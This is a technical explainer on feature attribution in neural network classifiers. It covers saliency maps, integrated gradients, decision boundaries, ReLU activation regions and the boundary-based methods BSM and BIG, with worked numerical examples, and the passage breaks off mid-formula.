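# Boundary-based feature attribution and integrated gradients in neural network classifiers

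## Feature attribution, integrated gradients and decision boundaries

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. In an image classifier the features are usually pixels, so the scores form a heatmap that can be laid over the image. A doctor might use the heatmap to check which part of a scan led a network to predict a disease, and a developer might use it to find out why a network mislabelled a photograph.

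Feature attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The paper traces much of the disagreement to the methods' assumptions, including the reference input against which a method measures each feature. Integrated gradients, a popular method from 2017, usually uses a black image as the reference for image classifiers. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2022) proposed instead using the point nearest the input at which the network's prediction changes.

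### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes a score called a logit for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax doesn't change their order, so the logits alone determine the prediction.

The margin between the predicted class c and a rival class k is f_c(x) − f_k(x), where f_c(x) and f_k(x) are their logits. If a network gives "cat" a logit of 7 and "fox" a logit of 5, the margin is 2, and "fox" overtakes "cat" once the margin falls below zero.

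An attribution is a list of d numbers, one for each feature of x. It is computed for one output of the network, which may be a probability, a logit or a margin, and the choice of output affects the attribution.

### Saliency maps and saturation

A linear model's weights explain its score directly. The score is w·x + b, the sum of each feature times its weight, plus a constant b, so a feature's weight is how much the score rises when that feature increases by one unit. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but a linear function approximates it well close to any given input. The weights of that function are the slopes of the score with respect to each feature, and the list of these slopes is the gradient.

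In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this approximation to define the saliency map as the gradient of the class score with respect to the input, evaluated at that input. The larger the gradient at a pixel, the more a small change to that pixel would alter the score. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute gradient among a pixel's three colour channels. They used logits, noting that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

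A slope describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, and a feature can matter a great deal while its slope is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one feature and one ReLU, the most common kind of unit in image networks, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. The function is

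f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. This flattening is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the saliency map assigns x zero attribution, even though x is the only feature and raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

This also happens in real networks. In *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, the inventors of integrated gradients describe a photograph that a network labelled "fireboat" with probability 0.999961. When they multiplied each pixel by its slope, the products summed to only 0.000046, and the heatmap highlighted pixels below a bridge. They then brightened the photograph step by step from black. The probability had levelled off by about a fifth of full brightness, so the slopes at full brightness reflected almost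 none of the rise.

The softmax causes much of that collapse. With two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the margin, and at p = 0.999961 the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.00004. The same shrinkage occurs with a thousand classes. Logits have no such upper bound, though ReLU units inside a network can still make a logit level off, as in the one-feature example.

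### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy was to collect gradients on the way to the input as well as at the input. Their method, integrated gradients (IG), needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For images they suggested a black picture, though the formula accepts any input and the choice is open to dispute. IG moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies the average, feature by feature, by the distance travelled:

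IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here i is the feature's index, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The original paper states the formula for a probability, but it works the same way for a logit or a margin.

For the saturated function with input 2 and baseline 0, the line runs through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, up to x = 1, and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the feature an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

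A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. In the example, 5 points give 0.8 instead of 1, and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points usually keep the error within 5%, and they advise users to check the total and add points if it is off.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justify IG mainly by properties that they think any attribution method should have. They first looked for an experimental test, but found none that could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or an unnatural test image. For instance, deleting the top-ranked pixels may lower the network's score only because the network never saw images altered in this way during training.

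IG attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the input and the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line from the baseline to the input, the output's rate of change is the sum over all features of the slope for that feature times the difference between its input and baseline values. Integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in output.

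Sensitivity has two requirements. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. Second, a feature that never affects the output must receive an attribution of zero. The saliency map violates the first requirement, as the saturated function shows. IG satisfies it because, by completeness, the attribution of the one differing feature must equal the whole difference in output.

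Implementation invariance requires that networks giving the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if their internal wiring differs. Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so saliency maps and IG both have this property. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through the layers by special rules, do not.

Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. Symmetry requires such features to receive equal attributions when they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

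In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues prove that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry, where a path method is any method that adds up gradients along one path from the baseline to the input. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) points out that an average over several paths can preserve symmetry too. The 2017 paper includes an example in which two symmetry-preserving methods give different answers. The output is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to the feature with value 1, because that feature is the smaller one all along the line. A method from the economics of cost sharing, which raises the features one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

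The properties also do not determine which baseline to use. For any baseline, such as a black or grey image, the attributions of IG sum to the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline, so the total depends on the baseline.

### Decision boundaries

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, which predicts one class where the margin, w·x + b, is positive and the other where it is negative. The boundary is the set of points where the margin is zero. This set is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent, with more.

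The weight vector w is perpendicular to this surface. Anyone who moves from one boundary point to another leaves w·x unchanged, so the move has no component in the direction of w. A vector perpendicular to a boundary is a normal vector. It also points along the shortest way across, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) use in *DeepFool*, a method for finding small changes that alter a prediction. The distance from an input x to the boundary is

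|w·x + b| / ||w||,

where ||w|| is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20 and the length of w is 5, so the boundary is 4 units away. The nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8), which lies straight back from x along w.

With more than two classes, the predicted class has a separate boundary with each other class. The normal vector of each boundary is the gradient of the margin, w_c − w_k, and the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the length of this vector. The nearest boundary therefore need not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, if one class scores 1 below the predicted class and its margin gradient has length 1, its boundary is 1 unit away, while a class that scores 2 below with a margin gradient of length 4 has a boundary half a unit away.

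Wang and colleagues start from a linear model with two classes, where the gradient of the score at every input is w, the normal vector of the decision boundary. The saliency map and the averaged gradient inside IG therefore both recover this vector, up to scale, for any input. Wang and colleagues regard it as the only faithful explanation of the classification. With more than two classes, this match can fail even in a linear model, because the gradient of the predicted class's logit is w_c, which in general is not perpendicular to any of the boundaries.

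### Adversarial examples and robust models

In trained image networks, the nearest decision boundary tends to be very close to the input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it another label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The adversarial example closest to a given image lies just across that image's nearest decision boundary.

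Linear classifiers also have this weakness. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain it with a linear score. If each of n pixels shifts by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score changes by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With thousands of pixels, these shifts add up to a large change. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read the digits.

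The usual defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulate as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all allowed changes δ.

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. For each training image, the procedure searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Often, a change is allowed if it shifts no pixel by more than a set amount. A robust model is a network trained this way, so that small changes rarely alter its prediction.

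Small changes to an image can still often fool robust models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 30 robust models for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes. On average they labelled 73.1% of unaltered images correctly, and 46.7% when an attacker could shift each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. Their robustness also came with lower accuracy on unaltered images, 8.5 percentage points below ordinary networks of matching design. Robust models' decision boundaries also differ from the ones people would draw. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen robust models not used to make the images agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while people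 agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Two things an attribution could describe

The gradient of a deep network varies across inputs, so the gradient at an image and the normal vector at its nearest decision boundary can rank the pixels differently. An attribution method therefore has to favour one or the other. Wang and colleagues favour the boundary. They compute a saliency map at the nearest boundary point and use the same point as the baseline for a version of IG. The right choice depends on whether an attribution should describe the boundary that separates the input from another class or the behaviour of the score near the input.

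## Why a ReLU network's gradient can miss the nearest boundary

In a two-class linear classifier, the gradient of the margin is the same at every input and perpendicular to the decision boundary. A ReLU network is only piecewise linear, so its gradient at an input depends on the piece that contains the input. The nearest decision boundary may lie in another piece with a different gradient.

### Activation regions

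Each unit in the first hidden layer applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the input features plus a bias, w·x + b. The unit is on where this value is positive and off where it is negative. The hyperplane w·x + b = 0 separates these two regions of the input space.

A unit in the second layer takes a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs. As long as no first-layer unit switches, this sum is also a linear function of the input, so the second-layer unit's wall is flat too. Where it crosses a first-layer unit's wall, a term enters or leaves the sum, and it bends. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a small example with two input features. The walls of three first-layer units are straight lines that cut the plane into 7 regions. The wall of one second-layer unit runs through 6 of these regions, bending at each line it crosses, and forms a closed ring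 of six straight pieces. It splits each of the 6 regions in two, making 13 in all.

An activation region is a set of inputs for which the same ReLU units are on. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) proves that these regions are convex shapes with flat sides and that they fit together without gaps or overlaps. Except for special choices of weights, crossing from one region into the next switches exactly one unit. The results also cover networks with convolutional layers, skip connections and max pooling, which are common in image classifiers.

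The network is linear inside a region because ReLU there only multiplies each unit's sum by a fixed 1 or 0. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, write these ones and zeros as masks. For a network with two hidden layers, let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The logits are then

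f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the W's are the layers' weights and the b's their constants. Multiplying this out gives f(x) = Ax + a, with A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and a constant vector a. The masks stay the same throughout the region, so A and a do too. Each row of A is the gradient of one class's logit. In the next region an entry of a mask has changed, and A usually changes with it. There are exceptions: *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that neighbouring regions can share one formula if, for example, an entire layer is off in both.

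Trained networks have many regions. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), Sotoudeh and Thakur devised a way to find every point along a straight line where a network's formula changes. They applied it to lines from a black image to photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The average line had about 2,600 linear pieces in the smallest of their three convolutional networks and about 14,000 in the largest.

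### Boundary segments and their extensions

Inside one region the logits of the predicted class c and a rival class k are both linear, so their margin is linear as well:

m(x) = g·x + h.

Here g is the difference between two rows of A, and h is a constant. The margin formula is zero on a hyperplane perpendicular to g. However, Croce and Hein (2018) point out in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* that the formula is valid only inside the region. So the hyperplane is a boundary of the network only where it passes through the region, and this flat piece is called a boundary segment. (With more than two classes, c and k must also have the two highest logits there.) The rest of the hyperplane is an extended boundary, where the margin would be zero if the region's formula also held outside it.

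A ReLU network's output is continuous, so the flat pieces of the decision boundary in neighbouring regions meet at the wall between them. The boundary can bend wherever it crosses a wall.

The gradient of the margin at an input is the vector g of the input's region. It is perpendicular to that region's hyperplane even if no part of the hyperplane belongs to the actual decision boundary. Wang and colleagues make this argument about the saliency map, which they treat as a projection of the input onto a boundary. With more than two classes, the argument holds for the margin's gradient but, as in a linear model, not generally for a single logit's gradient.

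The nearest point on the hyperplane may lie outside the region in two cases, which Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020) illustrate in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*. The hyperplane may cross the region elsewhere, so that a real boundary segment exists but is farther from the input than the distance the formula gives. Or the hyperplane may miss the region entirely, so that the region contains no boundary with that class.

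### A worked example

Consider a network with two input features and two classes whose margin is

m(x₁, x₂) = 1 + ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) − 4 ReLU(x₂ − 2).

The first two ReLU terms add up to the absolute value of x₁, so the margin grows as x₁ moves away from zero in either direction. The last term lowers the margin only when x₂ exceeds 2. The units switch on or off at the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, which divide the plane into four activation regions.

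| Region | Margin in the region | Where that formula is zero | Boundary in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 2 | 1 + x₁ | x₁ = −1 | none |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 2 | 1 − x₁ | x₁ = 1 | none |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 2 | 9 + x₁ − 4x₂ | x₂ = (9 + x₁)/4 | a half-line rising to the right from (0, 2.25) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 2 | 9 − x₁ − 4x₂ | x₂ = (9 − x₁)/4 | a half-line rising to the left from (0, 2.25) |

The real decision boundary is a shallow V with its lowest point at (0, 2.25). The network predicts the first class below the V and the second class above it.

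At the input (2, 1), the margin is 1 + 2 = 3 and its gradient is (1, 0), so small changes in x₂ don't affect the margin. If the formula 1 + x₁ held everywhere, the shortest way to the boundary would be to lower x₁ by 3, to (−1, 1). But the formula stops holding at x₁ = 0, where the margin has fallen to 1. Further left, the margin rises again, reaching 2 at (−1, 1), so there is no boundary anywhere on this horizontal line.

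To find the nearest real boundary point, start with the segment on the right, where 9 + x₁ − 4x₂ = 0. Its normal vector is (1, −4), which has length √17. At the input this formula gives 9 + 2 − 4 = 7, so the distance to the line is 7/√17, or about 1.70. Stepping that far against the normal vector leads to

(2, 1) − (7/17) × (1, −4) = (27/17, 45/17) ≈ (1.59, 2.65).

This point has x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 2, so the formula applies there and the boundary is real.

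The nearest point on the left segment is its end at (0, 2.25), about 2.36 from the input. The segment's line, 9 − x₁ − 4x₂ = 0, passes only 3/√17, or about 0.73, from the input, but the nearest point on that line, about (2.18, 1.71), is in the input's own region. The margin there is 1 + x₁, or about 3.18, so that part of the line is an extended boundary. The nearest boundary point overall is therefore (27/17, 45/17).

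The gradient at the input and the normal vector at this point rank the features in opposite orders. The gradient (1, 0) gives all the weight to x₁, while the normal vector (1, −4) gives x₂ four times the weight of x₁, with the opposite sign. The angle between the two vectors is about 76 degrees. Both describe the network correctly, because x₂ has no effect on the margin close to the input, but the smallest change that alters the prediction consists mostly of raising x₂.

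For some inputs, the nearest boundary point has no single normal vector. The nearest boundary point to (0.25, 1) is the tip of the V at (0, 2.25), where segments with normal vectors (1, −4) and (−1, −4) meet. The margin has no gradient there, but software usually sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, which would give (0, −4), a vector perpendicular to neither segment. Such corners may matter in larger networks too, since Croce and Hein found that, within a given region, the boundary point closest to an input typically lies on the region's walls.

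### Evidence from trained networks

The example was constructed to show this failure, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way. Wang and colleagues infer from experience with adversarial attacks that they often do. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by the same amount, as Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on a linear classifier does, but it takes the sign of each shift from a gradient computed once, at the original image. Iterated attacks take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one, and usually succeed more often than the single-step attack.

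If the input and the boundary were in the same activation region of a two-class network, the gradient would be the same at every step and recomputing it would gain nothing. The advantage of iterated attacks is therefore evidence that gradients change on the way to the boundary. It doesn't show how much they change, and a gradient that turns by a few degrees would still approximate the normal vector well. Other differences between the attacks can also contribute to the advantage. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the iterated method DeepFool finds smaller changes than the single-step fast gradient sign method while fooling a similar share of images. But DeepFool looks for the shortest change, whereas the fast gradient sign method shifts all pixels by the same amount, including those that hardly matter.

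Iteration can also fail to find the boundary. DeepFool repeatedly steps to where the current formula is zero. In the worked example, it moves from (2, 1) to (−1, 1), then alternates between (1, 1) and (−1, 1) forever, because the slope in x₂ is zero at every point it visits.

Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how much the gradient changes between an image and a copy altered by the fast gradient sign method, using cases where the copy received a different label. They compared the gradient at the image with the gradients in all the linear pieces along the straight line to the copy. The average difference, weighted by the length of the pieces, was more than 250%. The lines also crossed more pieces than lines of equal length in random directions, 1.78 times as many in the median case for normally trained CIFAR-10 networks. This is strong evidence against treating the network as linear over such a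 distance. However, the nearest boundary is usually closer than the altered copy, so the gradient may change less on the way there.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives a test that can confirm that the boundary predicted by a region's formula is the nearest real one. The test compares the distance from an input to that boundary with the distance to the nearest wall of the input's region. If the boundary is closer, it is real and no other boundary is closer. If the wall is closer, the distance to the wall is only a lower limit on the distance to the real boundary. In the worked example, the nearest wall is 1 away and the predicted boundary is 3 away, so the test guarantees only that no boundary lies within a distance of 1.

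Croce and colleagues applied the test to nine normally trained networks, three each for handwritten digits, traffic signs and pictures of clothing. The boundary was closer than the wall for at most 1.12% of test images, and for none in the three convolutional networks. So for nearly all these images, the formula for the input's own region could not establish where the nearest boundary was. A failed test doesn't prove that the gradient is wrong, because the nearest wall may lie off to one side, or the region behind it may have almost the same gradient.

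Fromherz and colleagues found misleading extensions in practice. They used four small, adversarially trained networks and searched the regions around 100 images of handwritten digits for a boundary within a distance of 0.25. The basic version of their search stops without an answer if the nearest point on a region's extended boundary still has the original label. This happened for 7 to 16 of the 100 images, depending on the network. Some of these regions did not contain the image itself, so the figures don't measure how often the gradient at the input fails.

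Other results suggest that the gradient is often a reasonable first guess. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports that DeepFool typically needs fewer than four steps to change a modern image classifier's prediction, and cites findings that decision boundaries curve little near real images. But it also reports that, for a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's total change was often not parallel to the normal vector at the boundary point it reached. The two would be parallel at the nearest boundary point, unless that point was a corner.

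### Networks with smooth activations

Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, replace ReLU with a smooth function. A common choice is GELU, which *Sparsity Hurts* (2026) gives as

GELU(x) = x × Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. GELU resembles ReLU far from zero but bends gradually around it. As *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) notes, functions of this kind have no stretch where the output is exactly zero and no clear stretch where the slope is 1. A GELU network therefore has no activation regions in the exact sense, and its decision boundaries are generally curved. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, suggest that "soft" regions might serve as an approximate description.

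Transformers would not be piecewise linear even with ReLU, because their attention layers multiply together quantities that each depend on the input. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) shows the effect in a simpler component, the gated linear unit, which applies an activation function to one weighted sum and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. With ReLU as the activation function, the input space still divides into regions, but the output within each is quadratic.

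Some of the geometry also holds for smooth networks. At a boundary point, the gradient of the margin is still perpendicular to the boundary, provided it isn't zero. The gradient at the input still gives a linear approximation of the margin, which can place a boundary where none exists.

The gradient still misses the nearest boundary when GELU replaces every ReLU in the worked example. The margin at (2, 1) becomes about 3.54 and the gradient about (1.17, 0.33). The linear approximation puts the nearest boundary at about (−0.80, 0.20), but the actual margin there is 1.72. The nearest real boundary point is about (1.45, 2.73), where the normal vector is about (1.26, −3.96). The gradient now gives x₂ some weight, but with the opposite sign from the normal vector, because GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. A small increase in x₂ therefore raises the margin before larger increases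 lower it.

Smoothness helps very close to a boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite a theorem that the angle between the gradient at an input and the normal vector at its nearest boundary point approaches zero as the input approaches the boundary. How close the input must be for a given angle depends on how sharply the network's gradient turns.

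## How boundary-based attributions are built

At the input (2, 1) in the worked example, the gradient is nonzero only in x₁, although the nearest decision boundary depends mostly on x₂. Wang and colleagues' two attribution methods take that boundary into account.

### The two definitions

Both methods need x′, the closest adversarial example to the input x. Let c = F(x) be the class that the network predicts for x. Wang and colleagues require that F(x′) differs from c and that every point closer to x than x′, in straight-line distance, still has the label c. Strictly, x′ is the nearest boundary point, where two classes tie, and a computed adversarial example lies slightly beyond it.

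The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient of the predicted class's logit at that point:

BSM(x) = ∂f_c(x′)/∂x′.

The class c is still the one predicted for the original input, even though the classifier predicts a different class at x′. Like an ordinary saliency map, BSM is a gradient.

Wang and colleagues see an obvious limitation in BSM, which is that it uses one boundary segment when even a small network has many segments near an input. They therefore also propose boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), which is IG with x′ as the baseline:

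BIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The baseline is different for every input, and the user no longer chooses it. The path from x′ to x is a straight line, unlike the path in adversarial gradient integration, a related method that follows the curved route of an adversarial search. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 points on the line.

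Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced IG, had advised against adversarial baselines. They imagine a picture of a microscope, altered slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. As a baseline for explaining an elephant, it would pass the first check they recommend, a score near zero, but traces of the microscope could appear in the heatmap. They wanted a baseline with no content, such as a black image. BIG's baseline has content, but nearly all of it is also in the input. The formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the two images, which is small, so an unrelated object can't appear in this way.

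In a ReLU network the integral is a weighted average. The gradient is constant inside each activation region, so each region on the line contributes its gradient in proportion to the length of line inside it. If the line spends a fraction λ₁ of its length in a region with gradient g¹, a fraction λ₂ in a region with gradient g², and so on, then

BIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (λ₁g¹ᵢ + λ₂g²ᵢ + …).

BIG also keeps IG's completeness with respect to its own baseline, so its attributions add up to f_c(x) − f_c(x′). If the output is the margin instead of a logit, the second term is zero because the margin is zero on the boundary, and the attributions add up to the prediction's margin.

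### Attributions in the worked example

The margin in the example is

m(x₁, x₂) = 1 + ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) − 4 ReLU(x₂ − 2).

At the input (2, 1), the margin equals 3, and the nearest boundary point is (27/17, 45/17), or about (1.59, 2.65). The methods give the following attributions for the margin.

| Method | Baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | none | 1 | 0 | – |
| IG | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
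| IG | (4, 4) | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| BSM | none | 1 | −4 | – |
| BIG | (27/17, 45/17) | 7/17 ≈ 0.41 | 44/17 ≈ 2.59 | 3 |

The saliency map describes only small changes at the input, where x₂ has no effect.

IG from (0, 0) divides the margin's increase, from 1 at the origin to 3 at the input, between x₁ and x₂. The line between the two points stays in the region x₂ < 2, where x₂ has no effect on the margin, so IG attributes the entire increase of 2 to x₁.

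From the baseline (4, 4), where the margin is −3, the margin increases by 6 to the input, so the IG attributions sum to 6. The line starts on the far side of the decision boundary and crosses it at (3.4, 3.1). Over the first two-thirds of the line, x₂ is above 2 and the margin's slope in x₂ is −4. The slope is 0 over the rest, so it averages −8/3. The input's x₂ is 3 lower than the baseline's, so the attribution of x₂ is −3 × (−8/3) = 8. The attribution of x₁ is −2 because x₁ falls from 4 to 2 along the line, which lowers the margin.

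Both IG results are correct for their baselines, but they differ on which feature matters more and whether x₁ supports the prediction. Sarpong and Commey describe the baseline as a decision about what counts as the "absence" of a feature, and nothing in this network makes 0 or 4 the natural value for absence. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a variant of IG, describes the usual remedy, which is to average over many baselines, often drawn from the training data. BIG uses a single baseline determined by the classifier.

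BSM gives (1, −4), the normal vector of the nearest boundary segment, so near that segment, raising x₂ lowers the margin four times as fast as raising x₁ increases it.

To compute BIG, take the line from (27/17, 45/17) to (2, 1). Along it x₁ rises by 7/17 and x₂ falls by 28/17. The first 11/28 of the line lies above x₂ = 2, where the gradient is (1, −4), and the remaining 17/28 lies below, where the gradient is (1, 0). The average gradient is therefore (1, −11/7). Multiplying by the changes in the features gives

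BIG₁ = 7/17 × 1 = 7/17 and BIG₂ = −28/17 × (−11/7) = 44/17.

These add up to 51/17 = 3, the full margin, and x₂ accounts for 86% of it.

BSM and BIG give x₂ attributions of opposite sign. BSM's is negative because a higher x₂ would count against the prediction. BIG's is positive because x₂ is lower at the input than at the boundary point, and this low value supports the prediction. Lowering x₂ from 2.65 to 2 raises the margin by 2.59, and lowering it further to 1 adds nothing. The sizes of the two methods' attributions can't be compared directly, because BSM measures slopes and BIG measures amounts of margin.

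A simpler method multiplies the gradient at the boundary point by the difference between the input and that point, without averaging. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes this method, using the nearest point where the network's output is zero. In the worked example, it gives x₁ the same 7/17 as BIG but gives x₂ 112/17, for a total of 7 instead of 3. The error arises because the method extends the slope of −4 all the way to the input, although that slope applies only above x₂ = 2.

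Montavon and colleagues found that attributions from this method also did not sum to the network's output in practice. They trained a small network to detect a digit from 0 to 3 placed next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. As the reference point, they used the nearest point where the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value. The heatmaps were mostly positive, but their totals left out a large part of the output. Averaging the gradient along the line from the reference point to the input, as BIG does, removes this error.

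### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes shows what the boundary baseline does to an attribution. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, positive for the predicted class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the smallest change that reaches the boundary as −f(x)w/||w||², so

x′ = x − f(x)w/||w||² and xᵢ − x′ᵢ = f(x)wᵢ/||w||².

The gradient is w everywhere on the line. Multiplying the difference by the gradient gives

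BIGᵢ(x) = f(x) × wᵢ²/||w||².

The squared weights add up to ||w||², so the attributions add up to f(x), as completeness requires. For the same classifier, integrated gradients from the zero baseline gives feature i an attribution of xᵢwᵢ, and these attributions add up to f(x) − b.

Take the classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and compare two inputs.

| Input | Score | IG from (0, 0) | BIG |
|---|---|---|---|
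| (3, 4) | 20 | (9, 16) | (7.2, 12.8) |
| (9, −1) | 18 | (27, −4) | (6.48, 11.52) |

At (9, −1), IG gives x₂ a negative attribution because the score is lower at x₂ = −1 than at x₂ = 0. BIG gives x₂ a positive attribution, larger than that of x₁, because its baseline is (6.84, −3.88) and increasing x₂ from −3.88 to −1 raises the score.

In both rows, x₁ receives 36% of BIG's total and x₂ receives 64%. These shares are wᵢ²/||w||², which doesn't depend on x, so in a linear classifier BIG has the same pattern for every input and varies only in overall strength. The pattern is also the same for inputs of the opposite class, since reversing the sign of w leaves its squares unchanged. For a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, BIG would produce the same heatmap pattern for every image (ignoring the limits on pixel values). IG from a black baseline would produce different patterns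 because it multiplies each weight by the pixel's brightness, so black pixels receive zero attribution.

The formula also rules out attributions that oppose the prediction, because a square can't be negative. In this case, BIG can't show users which features of an image counted against its label.

Montavon and colleagues reached the same formula in 2015 and named it the w²-rule. They applied it to one ReLU unit at a time and passed the results back layer by layer, partly because finding the nearest zero of a whole network is slow and may fail. They saw the lack of negative values as an advantage, although they noted that it assumes a model without contradictory evidence.

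### When BIG can be negative

The nearest boundary point also constrains BIG in nonlinear networks. Suppose that x′ isn't a corner of the boundary and that no limit on the feature values restricts it. The line from x′ to x is then perpendicular to the boundary. If n is the gradient of the margin at x′, then x − x′ = s × n, where s is the distance to the boundary divided by the length of n. With ḡ for the average gradient on the line, BIG for the margin becomes

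BIGᵢ(x) = s × nᵢ × ḡᵢ.

In the worked example, s is 7/17, n is (1, −4) and ḡ is (1, −11/7). Multiplying them component by component again gives (7/17, 44/17). In a linear classifier, n and ḡ both equal w, so multiplying them squares each component of w.

BIG multiplies the normal vector, feature by feature, by the average gradient. A feature's attribution is negative only if its average slope on the line has the opposite sign from its slope at the boundary. A feature with zero slope at the boundary receives zero because the input and the baseline have the same value for it, even if it affects the margin elsewhere on the line. The additional gradients that distinguish BIG from BSM can therefore change the weights only of features that affect the margin at the nearest boundary.

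Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, also propose the closest boundary point as the baseline for IG, and add that it should resemble the training data. They argue that the attributions will then be positive, because the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. They tested this on synthetic two-class data, including simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, 53 of them informative. In the cases they show, the boundary baseline gave only positive attributions, while baselines farther away gave both positive and negative ones.

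Their argument holds for the gradient at the boundary point, but IG averages gradients over the whole line. Whether the average keeps the right signs depends on how the features interact. If the margin is a sum of separate functions of each feature, as in the worked example, no BIG attribution can be negative. If one were, resetting that feature of x′ to its value in the input would push the margin below zero and bring the point closer to the input. The result would be an adversarial example closer to the input than x′, which is impossible because x′ is already the closest one.

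Features that interact can break the rule. Take the margin

m(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂ + 5x₁²

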